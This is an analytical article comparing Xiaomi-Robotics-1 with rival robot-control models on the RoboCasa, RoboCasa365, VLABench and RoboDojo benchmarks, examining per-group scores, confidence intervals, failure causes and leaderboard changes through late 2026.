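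That software, MimicGen, generates new demonstrations from human ones. Four people recorded 50 demonstrations of each atomic task by steering the simulated arm. MimicGen cuts a demonstration into segments, each tied to one object, and shifts each segment to match the object's position in a new scene. It then joins the segments, runs the result on the simulated robot, and keeps it only if the robot succeeds. The model that Nasiriany and colleagues trained in 2024 succeeded 47.6% of the time with 3,000 generated demonstrations per task, compared with 28.8% with the human demonstrations alone.

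Guo and colleagues trained on "the official set of 300 synthetic demonstrations". The number presumably means 300 per task, or 7,200 in all, which matches one of the sets in the 2024 paper.

The test takes place in five fixed kitchens, two of them in styles that don't appear in the training data, and uses objects that are new to the robot. Nasiriany and colleagues gave their model 50 attempts at each task, while Guo and colleagues gave theirs 100 attempts at each, for a total of 2,400.

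RoboCasa's demonstrations include no work with two arms or soft materials. A good score therefore provides little evidence about jobs like refilling a printer.

### How much a lead of 1.9 points means

The closest competitor in Xiaomi's table is World2Act, a method published in March 2026, with 72.6%. If both models made 2,400 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.6 to +4.4 points. If World2Act made only the original 50 attempts per task, the interval runs from about −1.2 to +5.0. Both intervals pool all the attempts. Accounting for differences in task difficulty would narrow them a little, but probably not enough to exclude zero.

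Training also involves luck. *WorldToken* (2026) reports scores for two copies of a small model, trained on the same amount of data from different random starting points. On nine of the kitchen tasks, the copies averaged 70% and 72%. On one of those tasks, setting a mug under the coffee machine, they scored 33% and 42%. Some of that gap comes from chance in the test attempts, but two copies of the same model can differ by about as much as Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and World2Act do.

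The training data may differ too. RoboCasa's original 24-task test has no official leaderboard. GINIGEN-AI, which keeps a community list called the *RoboCasa Kitchen Leaderboard*, warns that published scores come from different set-ups. It ranks six models tested under one procedure and lists NVIDIA's Cosmos Policy separately because that model used 50 demonstrations and NVIDIA's own procedure. Guo and colleagues put Cosmos Policy in the same column as the others. Their scores for several competitors are identical to GINIGEN-AI's, so they probably took them from earlier publications instead of rerunning the models.

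Xiaomi's result can fairly be described as level with that of the best published model. Its 12.4-point lead over π0.5, which scored 62.1%, is much more certain. That gap is far too large to come from chance variation between attempts, and it agrees with the tests on real robots.

### What RoboCasa365 adds

*RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) expanded the simulator to 365 tasks, 65 atomic and 300 composite. Its 2,500 new kitchens combine 50 styles with 50 floor plans copied from American homes for sale on the property site Zillow. The robot is a single arm on a wheeled base, and 220 of the tasks require it to move around.

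For 300 of the tasks, people steered the simulated robot through 100 demonstrations each, for a total of 30,000 demonstrations and about 400 hours. Guo and colleagues say they used the official data with 100 demonstrations per task, which matches this set.

The standard test covers 50 tasks in three groups:

- 18 atomic tasks, all in the training data
- 16 composite tasks that are also in the training data, known as seen composites
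- 16 composite tasks that are not, known as unseen composites

A model gets 30 attempts at each task, and the time limit varies by task. An attempt counts only if it meets the simulator's success condition in time, with no partial credit.

"Unseen" here refers to the task, not the room. In the version of the test that Guo and colleagues followed, the kitchens come from the same 2,500 as the training demonstrations. A hundred demonstrations can cover at most a hundred kitchens, so the robot will usually not have practised that task in that kitchen, though it may have practised other tasks there. Xiaomi's household test was stricter in this respect, because all the rooms were new.

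### Where the 10.8 points come from

The previous best model, ABot-M0.6, averaged 46.6%. Guo and colleagues give these results for each group:

| Group | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | ABot-M0.6 | Lead in points | Contribution to overall lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic (18 tasks) | 80.2% | 79.4% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Seen composite (16 tasks) | 57.1% | 48.3% | 8.8 | 2.8 |
| Unseen composite (16 tasks) | 32.1% | 7.9% | 24.2 | 7.7 |
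| All 50 tasks | 57.4% | 46.6% | 10.8 | 10.8 |

The last column multiplies each lead by the group's share of the tasks:

(18/50 × 0.8) + (16/50 × 8.8) + (16/50 × 24.2) = 0.3 + 2.8 + 7.7 = 10.8

The unseen composites therefore account for about 71% of the lead, although they make up only 32% of the tasks.

All these percentages match whole numbers of successes if each task was attempted 30 times. On that basis, Xiaomi's model succeeded in 861 of 1,500 attempts and ABot-M0.6 in 699. Of the 162 extra successes, 4 were on atomic tasks, 42 on seen composite tasks and 116 on unseen ones.

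The two models are level on single skills, since four extra successes in 540 attempts are no evidence of a difference. On the unseen composites, the Wilson confidence intervals are 28% to 36% for Xiaomi's model and 6% to 11% for ABot-M0.6. Random variation in the attempts cannot plausibly explain a gap that wide.

ABot-M0.6 was unusually weak on the unseen composite tasks. Qwen-RobotManip was the best earlier model on them, with a success rate of 14.9%, although it averaged only 35.9% overall. Xiaomi's model still succeeded more than twice as often on these tasks.

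The overall score is given as 57.6% in the introduction to Xiaomi's technical report, but as 57.4% in the abstract and the results table. The three group scores average 57.4%, so the table is right and 57.6% is probably a slip.

### Combining known skills in a new task

In WaffleReheat, for example, one of the unseen composites, the robot has to open a microwave, put in a bowl containing a waffle, close the door and turn the microwave on. The training data includes 100 demonstrations each of opening a microwave, moving an object into it from the counter, closing it and turning it on, all as separate tasks, but none of the whole job. The model has to work out the order from the instruction, detect when each step is finished and start the next from wherever the last one left the arm.

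Some of the unseen tasks resemble the training data more than others. SteamInMicrowave, a composite task in the training data, ends with the robot putting a bowl into the microwave, closing the door and pressing start, so it includes most of the waffle task in sequence. By contrast, Nasiriany and colleagues note that PanTransfer, in which the robot tips vegetables out of a pan onto a plate, has little in common with the benchmark's other tasks, so recombining known skills would not be enough.

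Step counts offer a rough way to separate skill at individual steps from skill at combining them. Suppose a model completes every step as reliably as it completes atomic tasks, and nothing else goes wrong. With the number of steps that Nasiriany and colleagues list for each task, the expected scores are:

| Model | Seen composites, expected | Seen composites, actual | Unseen composites, expected | Unseen composites, actual |
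|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 50% | 57.1% | 46% | 32.1% |
| ABot-M0.6 | 48% | 48.3% | 44% | 7.9% |

The assumption is crude, because some steps are much harder than others. Still, it suggests that ABot-M0.6 had most of the necessary skills and could use them in sequences it had practised, but mostly failed when the sequence was new. Xiaomi's model also did worse on new sequences, though its drop was much smaller.

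The unseen tasks are not inherently harder than the seen composites. In a separate experiment, Nasiriany and colleagues trained NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 on 500 demonstrations of each of the 50 tasks, and it scored 42.1% on the normally unseen tasks and 40.6% on the seen composites. Xiaomi's model, tested in different kitchens, scored 32.1% on the normally unseen tasks without any demonstrations of them.

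Xiaomi writes on its project page that the benchmark results show its "generalization and scaling gains" carrying over to simulation. Handheld recordings from 1,700 kinds of place could well have helped with unfamiliar tasks. Nasiriany and colleagues found a similar benefit from varied training inside the simulator. After 50 demonstrations of each task in the normally unseen group, GR00T N1.5 succeeded 32.3% of the time when it had been pre-trained on 300 tasks, compared with 23.8% when it had been pre-trained on 50. But Guo and colleagues report no RoboCasa365 score for a version of their model trained without the handheld recordings, so this benchmark does not show how much of the lead came from them.

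### The gap to π0.5

In Xiaomi's table, π0.5 scores 16.9% on RoboCasa365, 40.5 points behind Xiaomi-Robotics-1. This gap exaggerates the difference between the two models. Nasiriany and colleagues obtained the π0.5 score by training the model on the benchmark themselves, using one processor for 48 hours and 64 examples at a time. They caution that the amount of computing can affect the results and do not present their ranking as conclusive.

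Guo and colleagues do not say how much computing they used for this benchmark, but work on such models can involve far more. In *Axiom-0*, Shu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 32 processors and 2,048 examples at a time to train a modified version of Xiaomi's model on the same tasks. A longer run might have raised π0.5's score considerably. The 12.4-point gap on the older benchmark is probably a better guide to how the two models compare.

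### An outside check and the reasons for failure

Shen and colleagues ran Xiaomi's released model on four scenes for each of the 50 tasks. It succeeded in 115 of 200 attempts, or 57.5%. Its scores for the three groups were 81.9%, 54.7% and 32.8%. With 200 attempts the interval is fairly wide, from 51% to 64%, but the results agree closely with Xiaomi's in every group.

They also examined 193 failures from an earlier run of 893 and estimated how common each cause was across the whole set. The model went for the wrong target in 24% of failures. In one attempt, it turned the front-left knob on a stove when told to light the rear-left burner. In another 19%, it lost track of the steps. For example, it began stirring a pot of broccoli while the second piece was still on the counter. Physical mistakes caused 53% of failures, and in about 4% the robot was still making progress when time ran out.

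If many of the failures are bad decisions, a system that makes better decisions should be able to prevent some of them. Shen and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, monitor the camera images and step in when the robot stalled or chose the wrong object. GPT-6 Astra could reword the instruction or briefly take over the arm. Without further training of Xiaomi's model, the success rate rose from 57.5% to 70.5%, and from 32.8% to 53.1% on the unseen composites.

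With supervision, Xiaomi's model completed 37 attempts that it had failed alone, but failed 11 that it had completed alone. As a control, Shen and colleagues repeated the original instruction at regular intervals without GPT-6 Astra, and the success rate was 56.5%. The improvement therefore came mainly from the supervision rather than repeated prompting.

### The leaderboard since July

RoboCasa365 has an official leaderboard, and its maintainers have rerun at least one submitted model themselves, as *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) records. Xiaomi's claim to first place rests on a picture of that leaderboard dated 15 July 2026. By 3 October, according to the copy that Shu and colleagues reproduce, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had dropped to second:

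| Model | Overall | Unseen composite | Seen composite | Atomic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paimon-0 | 58.1% | 36.7% | 55.8% | 79.3% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 57.4% | 32.1% | 57.1% | 80.2% |
| Phasor-m7 | 56.8% | 31.5% | 57.4% | 78.7% |
| ProWAM | 48.1% | 18.2% | 46.5% | 76.0% |

Paimon-0's lead of 0.7 points equals 11 more successes in 1,500 attempts, so the top three were effectively tied. ABot-M0.6, which ranked second behind Xiaomi's model in July, was sixth.

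Xiaomi's release of the model in August helped its competitors. Shu and colleagues built Axiom-0, a modified version, from the released weights, and it reached a 62.3% success rate over 2,500 attempts. They added a training signal about three-dimensional space and a component that refines the network's internal representations before it generates a movement. Each change alone raised the score by about 3 points. Shu and colleagues did not test the unmodified model with the same amount of extra training, so some of the gain may have come from the training itself.

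By November, other systems were well ahead of Xiaomi-Robotics-1. Shen and colleagues report that HexaShell led the leaderboard with 85.6%, and that the best VLA working alone was minionx, with 62.6%. Paimon-0 also ranked above Xiaomi-Robotics-1, so Xiaomi's model can be no higher than fourth.

HexaShell, described in *HexaShell* (2026), uses a general-purpose model to look at the scene and write code that moves the arm. Unlike a VLA, it needs no network trained on robot movements. Its score depends heavily on notes from earlier runs, with a page for each of the 50 tasks that covers the order of the steps, useful measurements and how to judge success. Shen and colleagues report that it scored 59.3% without those notes, about the same as Xiaomi's model.

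Auriga, another system of this kind, had no notes, demonstrations or practice on the tasks. In StellarEdge AI's *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controls the robot through general measuring and movement tools. Auriga succeeded in 73.2% of 250 attempts at the 50 tasks, and in 57.5% of those at the unseen composites. The tests took place in the benchmark's ten separate target kitchens, so the scores are not directly comparable with Xiaomi's.

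Speed matters as well as success rate when choosing a robot. Xiaomi's model produces 16 movements at a time, which take 0.8 seconds to carry out in the simulator. Auriga pauses the simulation while GPT-6 Astra measures the scene and previews a movement, but in a real kitchen a pan on the stove would keep heating during that time.

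## VLABench, instructions that need interpretation

VLABench is a simulated test of whether a robot can follow indirect requests and cope with unfamiliar objects and surroundings. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in 59.1% of its attempts. A month earlier, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had reported the previous best, 53.2%, for a model called ERVLA in *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation*. Xiaomi's lead comes mostly from handling objects more reliably and coping better with changed backgrounds. The scores give little evidence that its model understands instructions better than ERVLA does.

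### What the benchmark tests

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *VLABench*, describe 100 kinds of task and more than 2,000 objects. They wanted instructions closer to the way people talk, because earlier benchmarks mostly relied on fixed templates. Guo and colleagues ran five groups of tests, which the benchmark calls tracks:

- **In-distribution:** the tasks and objects from training, with small differences.
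- **Cross-category:** kinds of object that were not in training, such as hot sauce in place of barbecue sauce.
- **Commonsense:** a description in place of the object's name.
- **Instruction:** a longer, more conversational request.
- **Texture:** different backgrounds and table surfaces.

*EnactOpt* (2026) reproduces examples of how one request changes between tracks. The plain instruction is to take the Steve Jobs book. On the commonsense track, the speaker wants the biography of "a visionary co-founder of a major tech company", so the robot has to work out who that is. On the instruction track, someone preparing a presentation on entrepreneurs asks for the Steve Jobs biography by name. Other requests on that track do not name the object. In one example from Sun and colleagues, the speaker wants something zesty to go with picnic sandwiches.

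The five tracks leave out the hardest parts of the original benchmark. Zhang and colleagues also had a track for new tasks, which differ from those in training, and one for composite tasks, such as turning over face-down cards and then choosing the best poker hand. None of the five models they tested completed any attempt at the new tasks, and the best succeeded in 2% of the composite ones. The released software, described in OpenMOSS's *VLABench* (2024), replaces the composite track with the texture track and leaves users to choose their own new tasks.

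All ten tasks in Xiaomi's test are therefore short. Zhang and colleagues' basic tasks average 120 time steps, while the composite tasks average more than 500. These tracks barely test the "superior long-horizon reasoning" that Guo and colleagues say their VLABench result highlights. They also contain no new tasks, the kind on which the model gained most in RoboCasa365.

### Success, progress and intention

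VLABench reports a success rate and a progress score, which here gives every step equal weight. It adds a third measure, the intention score, which shows whether the robot went towards the right object:

IS = 1 if d < 0.15 m, otherwise 0

Here d is the shortest distance between the gripper and the correct object during the attempt. Averaging over all attempts gives a percentage. Zhang and colleagues chose the 15 cm limit by experiment and used it in most cases.

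The intention score is a rough measure of understanding, because a gripper that reaches for the wrong book can easily pass within 15 cm of the right one. The score also sometimes fails to credit a correct choice. *One View, One Action* (2026), a paper on another robot model, notes that the scoring rule for intention does not fully match the condition for success in two tasks, selecting a chemistry tube and selecting a toy.

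Xiaomi's results appear to contain the same mismatch. On the in-distribution track, its average progress score was 85.0% and its average intention score was 79.8%. Progress could never exceed intention if the robot had to approach the correct object to make progress, so in some attempts it must have completed steps without receiving credit for intention.

### Training with written reasoning

Guo and colleagues trained only on the in-distribution demonstrations, 500 for each of the ten tasks. Software generated these using motion planners that were given the objects' positions. The test had 50 attempts per task on each of five tracks, or 2,500 in total. *When to Switch* (2026), a paper on a different method, follows the same design. OpenMOSS supplies fixed starting scenes, so laboratories can test different models on the same ones.

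Guo and colleagues also trained the network to write out reasoning steps, a method borrowed from ERVLA. For this method, Sun and colleagues add text to recordings of robots at work. For a robot moving clothes from a table into a box, the text gives the goal, the positions of visible objects and a nine-step plan. It then identifies the current step and describes the next movement, for example 3 cm forward and 5 cm left with the gripper open. A list of points traces the gripper's path through the camera image.

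Writing all this before every movement would slow the robot down, and a mistake in the text could lead to a wrong movement. Sun and colleagues therefore randomly drop the text from some training samples, so ERVLA learns from the text but can act without writing it. Guo and colleagues included the text in their model's training with a probability of 50%.

"Reasoning" is a slightly misleading name for the text that helped, which described the robot's movements. Sun and colleagues tested a simpler model with an average success rate of 19.0% on VLABench. Descriptions of the next movement added 4.1 points, and the gripper's path added 4.8. The goal, the plan and the explanation of the current step each lowered the score slightly when used alone. All the types of text together added 8.2 points.

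This training raised ERVLA's average success rate from 40.9% to 53.2%. The gain was 5.2 points on the commonsense track and at least 12 points on each of the others. The model seems to have learned more from the text about how to move than about what people mean.

Sun and colleagues' tests on physical robots suggest somewhat the opposite. In simple scenes, ERVLA scored 96% and π0.5 scored 97% when the instruction named the object. When the instruction referred to the object indirectly, ERVLA scored 42% and π0.5 scored 31%, but with only five attempts per task, that difference could easily be luck.

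Guo and colleagues report no VLABench score for their model without the reasoning text, so much of its 11-point lead over π0.5, which scored 48.1%, may come from that text. The comparison with ERVLA is more informative because both models learned from such text.

ERVLA is closely tied to Xiaomi-Robotics-1, so it is not really an outside competitor. Six people worked on both models, including Nan Sun, the first author of the ERVLA paper, and Xiaomi provided computing support for ERVLA. Both models combine a Qwen3-VL network with a second network that generates the movements, and both keep the second network from simply copying movements proposed by the first. They differ most in their training data. ERVLA learned from about 2,600 hours of public robot recordings with reasoning text, while Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had far more recordings, most of them from handheld grippers.

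### Results by track

| Track | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | ERVLA | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 75.6% | 69.7% | +5.9 | 0.4 to 11.4 |
| Cross-category | 53.0% | 47.0% | +6.0 | −0.2 to 12.2 |
| Commonsense | 48.4% | 44.0% | +4.4 | −1.8 to 10.6 |
| Instruction | 55.8% | 58.0% | −2.2 | −8.3 to 3.9 |
| Texture | 62.6% | 47.4% | +15.2 | 9.1 to 21.3 |
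| Average | 59.1% | 53.2% | +5.9 | 3.2 to 8.6 |

The intervals assume that ERVLA also made 500 attempts per track. Its 69.7% does not match a whole number of successes out of 500, so the number of attempts may have been different.

Xiaomi's overall lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but just over half of it comes from the texture track. Its lead averages 3.5 points on the other four tracks. ERVLA's small advantage on the instruction track could be due to chance.

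Comparing each score with the same model's in-distribution score shows how much each change hurt:

| Change from the in-distribution track | Points lost by Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Points lost by ERVLA | Points lost by π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of object | 22.6 | 22.7 | 27.2 |
| Description instead of a name | 27.2 | 25.7 | 21.5 |
| Conversational request | 19.8 | 11.7 | 17.2 |
| New backgrounds and tables | 13.0 | 22.3 | 20.5 |

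Xiaomi's model led ERVLA by 5.9 points on familiar objects and by 6 points on the cross-category track, which tests unfamiliar ones, so both models' scores fell by about the same amount. Guo and colleagues cite the 6-point lead as evidence of "effective generalization to unseen objects", but it does not show that Xiaomi's model adapts better to new objects than ERVLA does. The lead is still useful to someone who wants the robot to pick up unfamiliar objects.

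When the backgrounds changed, however, Xiaomi's model lost much less than the other two. The variety of places in the handheld recordings is a plausible reason, but, as with RoboCasa365, Guo and colleagues give no score for a version trained without those recordings.

### Better movement or better understanding

Xiaomi's average intention score was 69.9% and ERVLA's was 70.4%, a difference well within the range of chance. The two models approached the right object about equally often, but Xiaomi's completed the task more often. On the cross-category track, both had an intention score of 66.4%, and Xiaomi's success rate was 6 points higher.

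Dividing the success rate by the intention score gives a rough idea of how often a robot finishes the job once it is near the right object. The result is 85% for Xiaomi-Robotics-1, 76% for ERVLA and 74% for π0.5. ERVLA's advantage over π0.5 therefore came mostly from approaching the right object more often.

*UNITAS* (2026) reports that another model, X-VLA, had an average intention score of 70.2%, about the same as Xiaomi's and ERVLA's, but a success rate of only 29.4%. X-VLA often got near the right object but then failed to complete the task.

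Xiaomi's lead over ERVLA therefore most likely comes from better movement. That would also fit the pre-training, which mostly taught the model how grippers move. The evidence is indirect, however, because a poor grasp of the right book and a good grasp of the one beside it get the same intention score. So some of the improvement could come from telling neighbouring objects apart at close range.

The commonsense track is a better test of understanding, because Zhang and colleagues made it by changing the wording of the in-distribution track's instructions, and the robot still has to make the same kinds of movement. When a description replaced the object's name, Xiaomi's success rate fell from 75.6% to 48.4%, and its intention score fell from 79.8% to 58.2%. Most of the extra failures probably began with the wrong choice of object, so more practice at grasping would not help much with them.

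People giving a robot instructions are more likely to get what they want if they name the object, as in "Bring me the cola," than if they only say they are thirsty.

### Scores published since July

*UNITAS* describes a model that uses three-dimensional information about the scene. The model's October scores show that a different approach can do better on indirect requests. It succeeded in 53.8% of attempts on the commonsense track, 5.4 points more than Xiaomi-Robotics-1. Chance could explain that lead, but the gap in intention scores was larger, with 68.5% for UNITAS and 58.2% for Xiaomi's model. Without its pre-training stage, UNITAS still succeeded in 49.0% of attempts, about the same as Xiaomi's model, so large-scale movement training does not seem necessary for this track.

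The two models also scored about the same on familiar tasks, UNITAS at 75.1% and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 at 75.6%. With new kinds of object, UNITAS scored 28.9% and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 scored 53.0%. Neither model is better at everything the benchmark tests.

These comparisons depend on scores that laboratories publish themselves. OpenMOSS has announced a new leaderboard, which would make it easier to compare models under the same conditions. For now, papers tend to reuse the same measurements. The π0.5 scores in Xiaomi's report are identical to those in the ERVLA paper and *UNITAS*, so they do not count as three independent tests.

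With only ten tasks, one task can also change the average considerably. In *One View, One Action*, a new method raised π0.5's success rate at selecting a chemistry tube from 6% to 78%. A gain that large on one task raises a ten-task average by 7.2 points, more than Xiaomi's lead over ERVLA. Guo and colleagues' results table gives scores by track but not by task, so we can't tell from it whether their model improved on all ten tasks or mainly on one or two.

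## RoboDojo, where the best model fails most attempts

In July 2026 Xiaomi-Robotics-1 set a record on RoboDojo, a simulated test for two-armed robots, by succeeding in 13.93% of its attempts. The previous best model, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, had succeeded in 8.80%. The record lasted less than three weeks, and by November the best systems were succeeding more than 80% of the time.

### What the 42 tasks test

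Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, set out to build something harder than earlier benchmarks, which in their view relied too much on short tasks with similar movements. Their benchmark has 18 tasks for real robots and 42 simulated ones, which fall into five groups:

- **Generalisation (12 tasks):** half the attempts take place in altered scenes, with new backgrounds and lighting and up to 25 stray objects on the table.
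- **Precision (8 tasks):** a small error ruins the attempt, as when the robot puts tubes into narrow holes.
- **Long-horizon (8 tasks):** the robot has to complete a series of steps, such as sorting several objects into different places.
- **Memory (6 tasks):** the right action depends on something the robot saw earlier.
- **Open (8 tasks):** the training data has no demonstrations of these tasks, though it does cover the skills they need.

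Models train on 100 demonstrations of each of the 34 tasks outside the open group, plus 100 recordings of simple pick-and-place work in cluttered scenes. This training data totals less than 21 hours.

During an attempt, the model receives images from a head camera and two wrist cameras, and the positions of the arms. The attempt ends when the robot passes the success check or reaches the task's step limit, according to *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026). Each model gets 50 attempts per task, and Chen and colleagues usually trained and tested three copies of each, for a total of 6,300 attempts per model.

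RoboDojo's score, from 0 to 100, gives partial credit for completed stages. The overall score and success rate are both averages of the five group results, so each memory task counts twice as much as each generalisation task.

Xiaomi's model scored 20.07, against 13.07 for Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA. If every success earned 100 points, its failed attempts averaged

(20.07 − 13.93) / (1 − 0.1393) ≈ 7 points

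On the four newly taught tasks, the corresponding figure was 60. The two tests use different stages and weights, but in RoboDojo the robot usually failed before it had done much of the task.

### One result, four percentages

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relative gain in success | (13.93 − 8.80) / 8.80 | 58.3% |
| Gain in percentage points | 13.93 − 8.80 | 5.13 points |
| Failure rate | 100 − 13.93 | 86.07% |
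| Relative drop in failures | (91.20 − 86.07) / 91.20 | 5.6% |

In their technical report, Guo and colleagues give the gain in percentage points. The relative gain is a reasonable way to compare training methods, and by that measure the new model succeeds about eight times for every five successes of the old one. Someone waiting for a robot to finish a job would notice much less difference, because in a hundred attempts the old model would fail about 91 times and the new one about 86.

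In the open group, the best earlier success rate was π0.5's 1.67%, and Xiaomi's model reached 3.58%. That is a relative gain of 114%, almost twice the overall gain, but the model still failed about 96% of attempts.

Luck is not a plausible explanation for the overall lead. Xiaomi's percentages match 918 successes in 6,300 attempts, and Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA's match 542. On that basis, the 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from about 4.0 to 6.2 points. (Counting every attempt equally, Xiaomi's success rate would be 14.6%, slightly higher than the average of the groups.)

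### Results by group

| Group | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 17.00% | 8.39% | 87.83% |
| Precision | 18.83% | 8.00% | 64.00% |
| Long-horizon | 23.67% | 14.92% | 74.25% |
| Memory | 6.56% | 12.11% | 74.33% |
| Open | 3.58% | 0.58% | 79.75% |
| Average | 13.93% | 8.80% | 76.03% |

The three human experts controlled the simulated robot with virtual-reality equipment, under the same time limits and success rules as the models. They failed about a quarter of the time, although each had more than 1,000 hours of practice and had helped record the benchmark's demonstrations.

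For the generalisation group, Guo and colleagues give only the combined result for ordinary and altered scenes. Separate results would be useful because the earlier models scored much lower in altered scenes. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA's score fell from 21.98 to 1.57, and π0.5's from 20.92 to 5.82. Xiaomi's model performed well with new backgrounds in VLABench, but its RoboDojo figures don't show whether it also performed well in altered scenes.

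#### Memory

Xiaomi's model did worse than Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA only on the memory tasks. Guo and colleagues gave Xiaomi's model no past observations, while Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA models memory explicitly. In one task, a conveyor belt carries an object out of sight, and the robot later has to pick out another of the same kind. A model that receives only the current images has no record of the first object. In another task, the robot watches a second arm put objects into a basket and then has to repeat the order.

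If Xiaomi's model had matched its rival's 12.11% on these tasks, its overall success rate would still have been only about 15.0%, so the missing memory explains little of the low average.

EventVLA stores important moments from earlier in the task, yet it succeeded in only 4.78% of the memory attempts. Chen and colleagues found that many of its failures came from moving poorly or carrying out the wrong step. Guo and colleagues write that their model "significantly outperforms all other models" on memory apart from Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA. Their table omits EventVLA, which their model beat by only 16 successes in 900 attempts, a difference that could be chance.

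#### Open instructions

The open tasks require familiar skills but have new goals. For example, picking things up is common in the training data, but none of the demonstrations cover the goal of the open task called "general pickup". All 30 models that Chen and colleagues tested succeeded in less than 2% of their open attempts.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to a weak link between language and movement. A model may recognise the objects and interpret the words correctly but still fail to produce the right sequence of actions. It has to identify the goal, choose a skill it learned for another purpose and carry it out accurately, and a mistake at any of these steps makes the attempt fail.

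The small training set probably makes this harder. Xiaomi's model succeeded 32.1% of the time on RoboCasa365's unseen composite tasks, which also require known skills in new combinations. It had trained there on 300 tasks and about 400 hours of demonstrations, compared with 34 tasks and 21 hours for RoboDojo. With so few tasks, a network can do well in training by linking each instruction to one routine, which helps little when the instruction is new.

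GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model without any robot training, had nearly the opposite strengths. The RoboDojo team let it choose one gripper position at a time from the camera images. According to the leaderboard figures in *HexaShell*, it succeeded in 31.00% of the open attempts and 38.67% of the memory attempts, but only 4.00% of the precision attempts. So the simulated robot was physically able to do the open tasks. Xiaomi's model controlled movement better but was much worse at deciding what to do.

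### What the low score means for a ready-to-use model

Guo and colleagues describe a model that can do a wide range of tasks in unfamiliar places "out-of-the-box". A 14% success rate is hard to reconcile with that description, especially since the model had trained on demonstrations of most of the tasks.

The amount of training helps to explain the gap. RoboDojo provides about 35 minutes of demonstrations per task, while Xiaomi's smaller set for the newly taught tasks averaged nine hours, roughly 15 times as much. The simulated arms also move differently from the robots in Xiaomi's recordings, and the model had already been trained on the household chores in other rooms. These differences limit how far a buyer can generalise from the household result, though they don't make it wrong. Someone with another make of robot and half an hour of demonstrations should expect a result closer to RoboDojo's.

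Of RoboDojo's task groups, the open group comes closest to testing a robot on tasks it hasn't been taught, and the success rate there was 3.58%. The model may have done better before fine-tuning, since training on 34 narrow tasks can weaken a network's response to other instructions. Guo and colleagues give no result for the model without that training.

Chen and colleagues designed RoboDojo to be hard, and a hard test can separate models that score similarly on other tests. *XPolicyLab* (2026), which describes the software that connects models to RoboDojo, also lists results from RoboTwin, an older benchmark for two-armed robots. In RoboTwin's ordinary scenes, FastWAM came first with 77.8% and π0.5 scored 70.7%. On RoboDojo their order was reversed, and π0.5 succeeded more than three times as often as FastWAM (6.91% against 2.03%).

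RoboDojo is less useful for ranking weaker models. Thirteen of the original 30 succeeded in less than 1% of their attempts, so their scores are hard to tell apart. For a model like Xiaomi's, though, the low average leaves plenty of room to measure improvement.

### Who runs the tests

Anyone can run the simulated tests privately, but results on the official leaderboard must go through the organisers' online system. Entrants may keep the model on their own computer, which receives the camera images and sends back movement commands. The organisers' software runs the simulation and determines whether the robot succeeded.

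To get a verified listing, an entrant must also submit results from three training runs, pass a check on hidden scene layouts, and release the trained model, code and videos. A non-profit foundation, AI MMLab Club, maintains the leaderboard, with universities as partners. Its rules bar companies from funding or taking part in the official evaluation.

Guo and colleagues say they followed the official protocol but do not say whether the organisers verified the result. *XPolicyLab* reproduces the official leaderboard of 4 August, which shows the same figures. Xiaomi released the model's weights a day later, so the entry may not have met every condition for verification by then.

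The models were also trained by different teams. Chen and colleagues trained the original 30, including Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA and π0.5, and Guo and colleagues copied those results into their table. Xiaomi trained its own model and had a strong incentive to make it perform as well as possible. A rerun of π0.5 in *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) gives some idea of how much such differences can matter. It scored 9.6%, compared with the official 6.9%, which would have put π0.5 ahead of the previous record. The rerun may have used different scene layouts, so training may not explain the whole difference. Xiaomi's model would still have led by about 4 points.

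### Results on real robots

Xiaomi's technical report gives no result for RoboDojo's real-robot tests. The tests cover 18 tasks, six on each of three two-armed robots, with 10 attempts per task. Before each attempt, a staff member lines up the live camera image with a stored one so that every model starts from the same arrangement. Three people then score the recording independently, without knowing which model they are watching. Guo and colleagues describe no comparable precautions for their tests.

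π0.5 did best in July, with a success rate of 12.8% and a score of 22.9. Xiaomi's earlier model, Xiaomi-Robotics-0, succeeded in 3.9% of its attempts. Human operators controlling the same robots succeeded every time.

The simulated results are a poor guide to how Xiaomi-Robotics-1 would do on real robots. InternVLA-A1 ranked 17th in simulation but second of the ten models tested on real robots. The real tasks differ from the simulated ones, and physical arms add other problems. Chen and colleagues saw several models make jerky or repeated movements, and one moved so erratically that staff had to watch it closely, whereas in simulation such movements only lower the score.

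Newer models do better on the real robots. *SLA* (2026) describes a single model that controls all three and succeeded in 33.9% of its attempts. It put an object in a safe in all 10 attempts and stacked bowls in 9 of 10, but it never inserted a charger, capped a pen or hung up the mugs.

### The leaderboard since July

By 4 August, G0.5 had narrowly overtaken Xiaomi's model, with a score of 20.23 and a success rate of 14.88%. A gap that small could be chance, but later models beat Xiaomi's by much more. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that in September GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.48% of its attempts and ranked above all 40 robot models then on the leaderboard. The best of those 40 succeeded in 19.34%.

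*HexaShell* reproduces part of the 30 October leaderboard, which Q0-Preview leads with 68.87%. Ten of the entries shown are ahead of Xiaomi-Robotics-1, so Xiaomi's model ranked eleventh at best. One of the ten, WALL-OSS-1.0-lite, is also a VLA. It succeeded in 34.97% of all its attempts and 19.58% of those with open instructions, so VLAs no longer all score near zero on such instructions.

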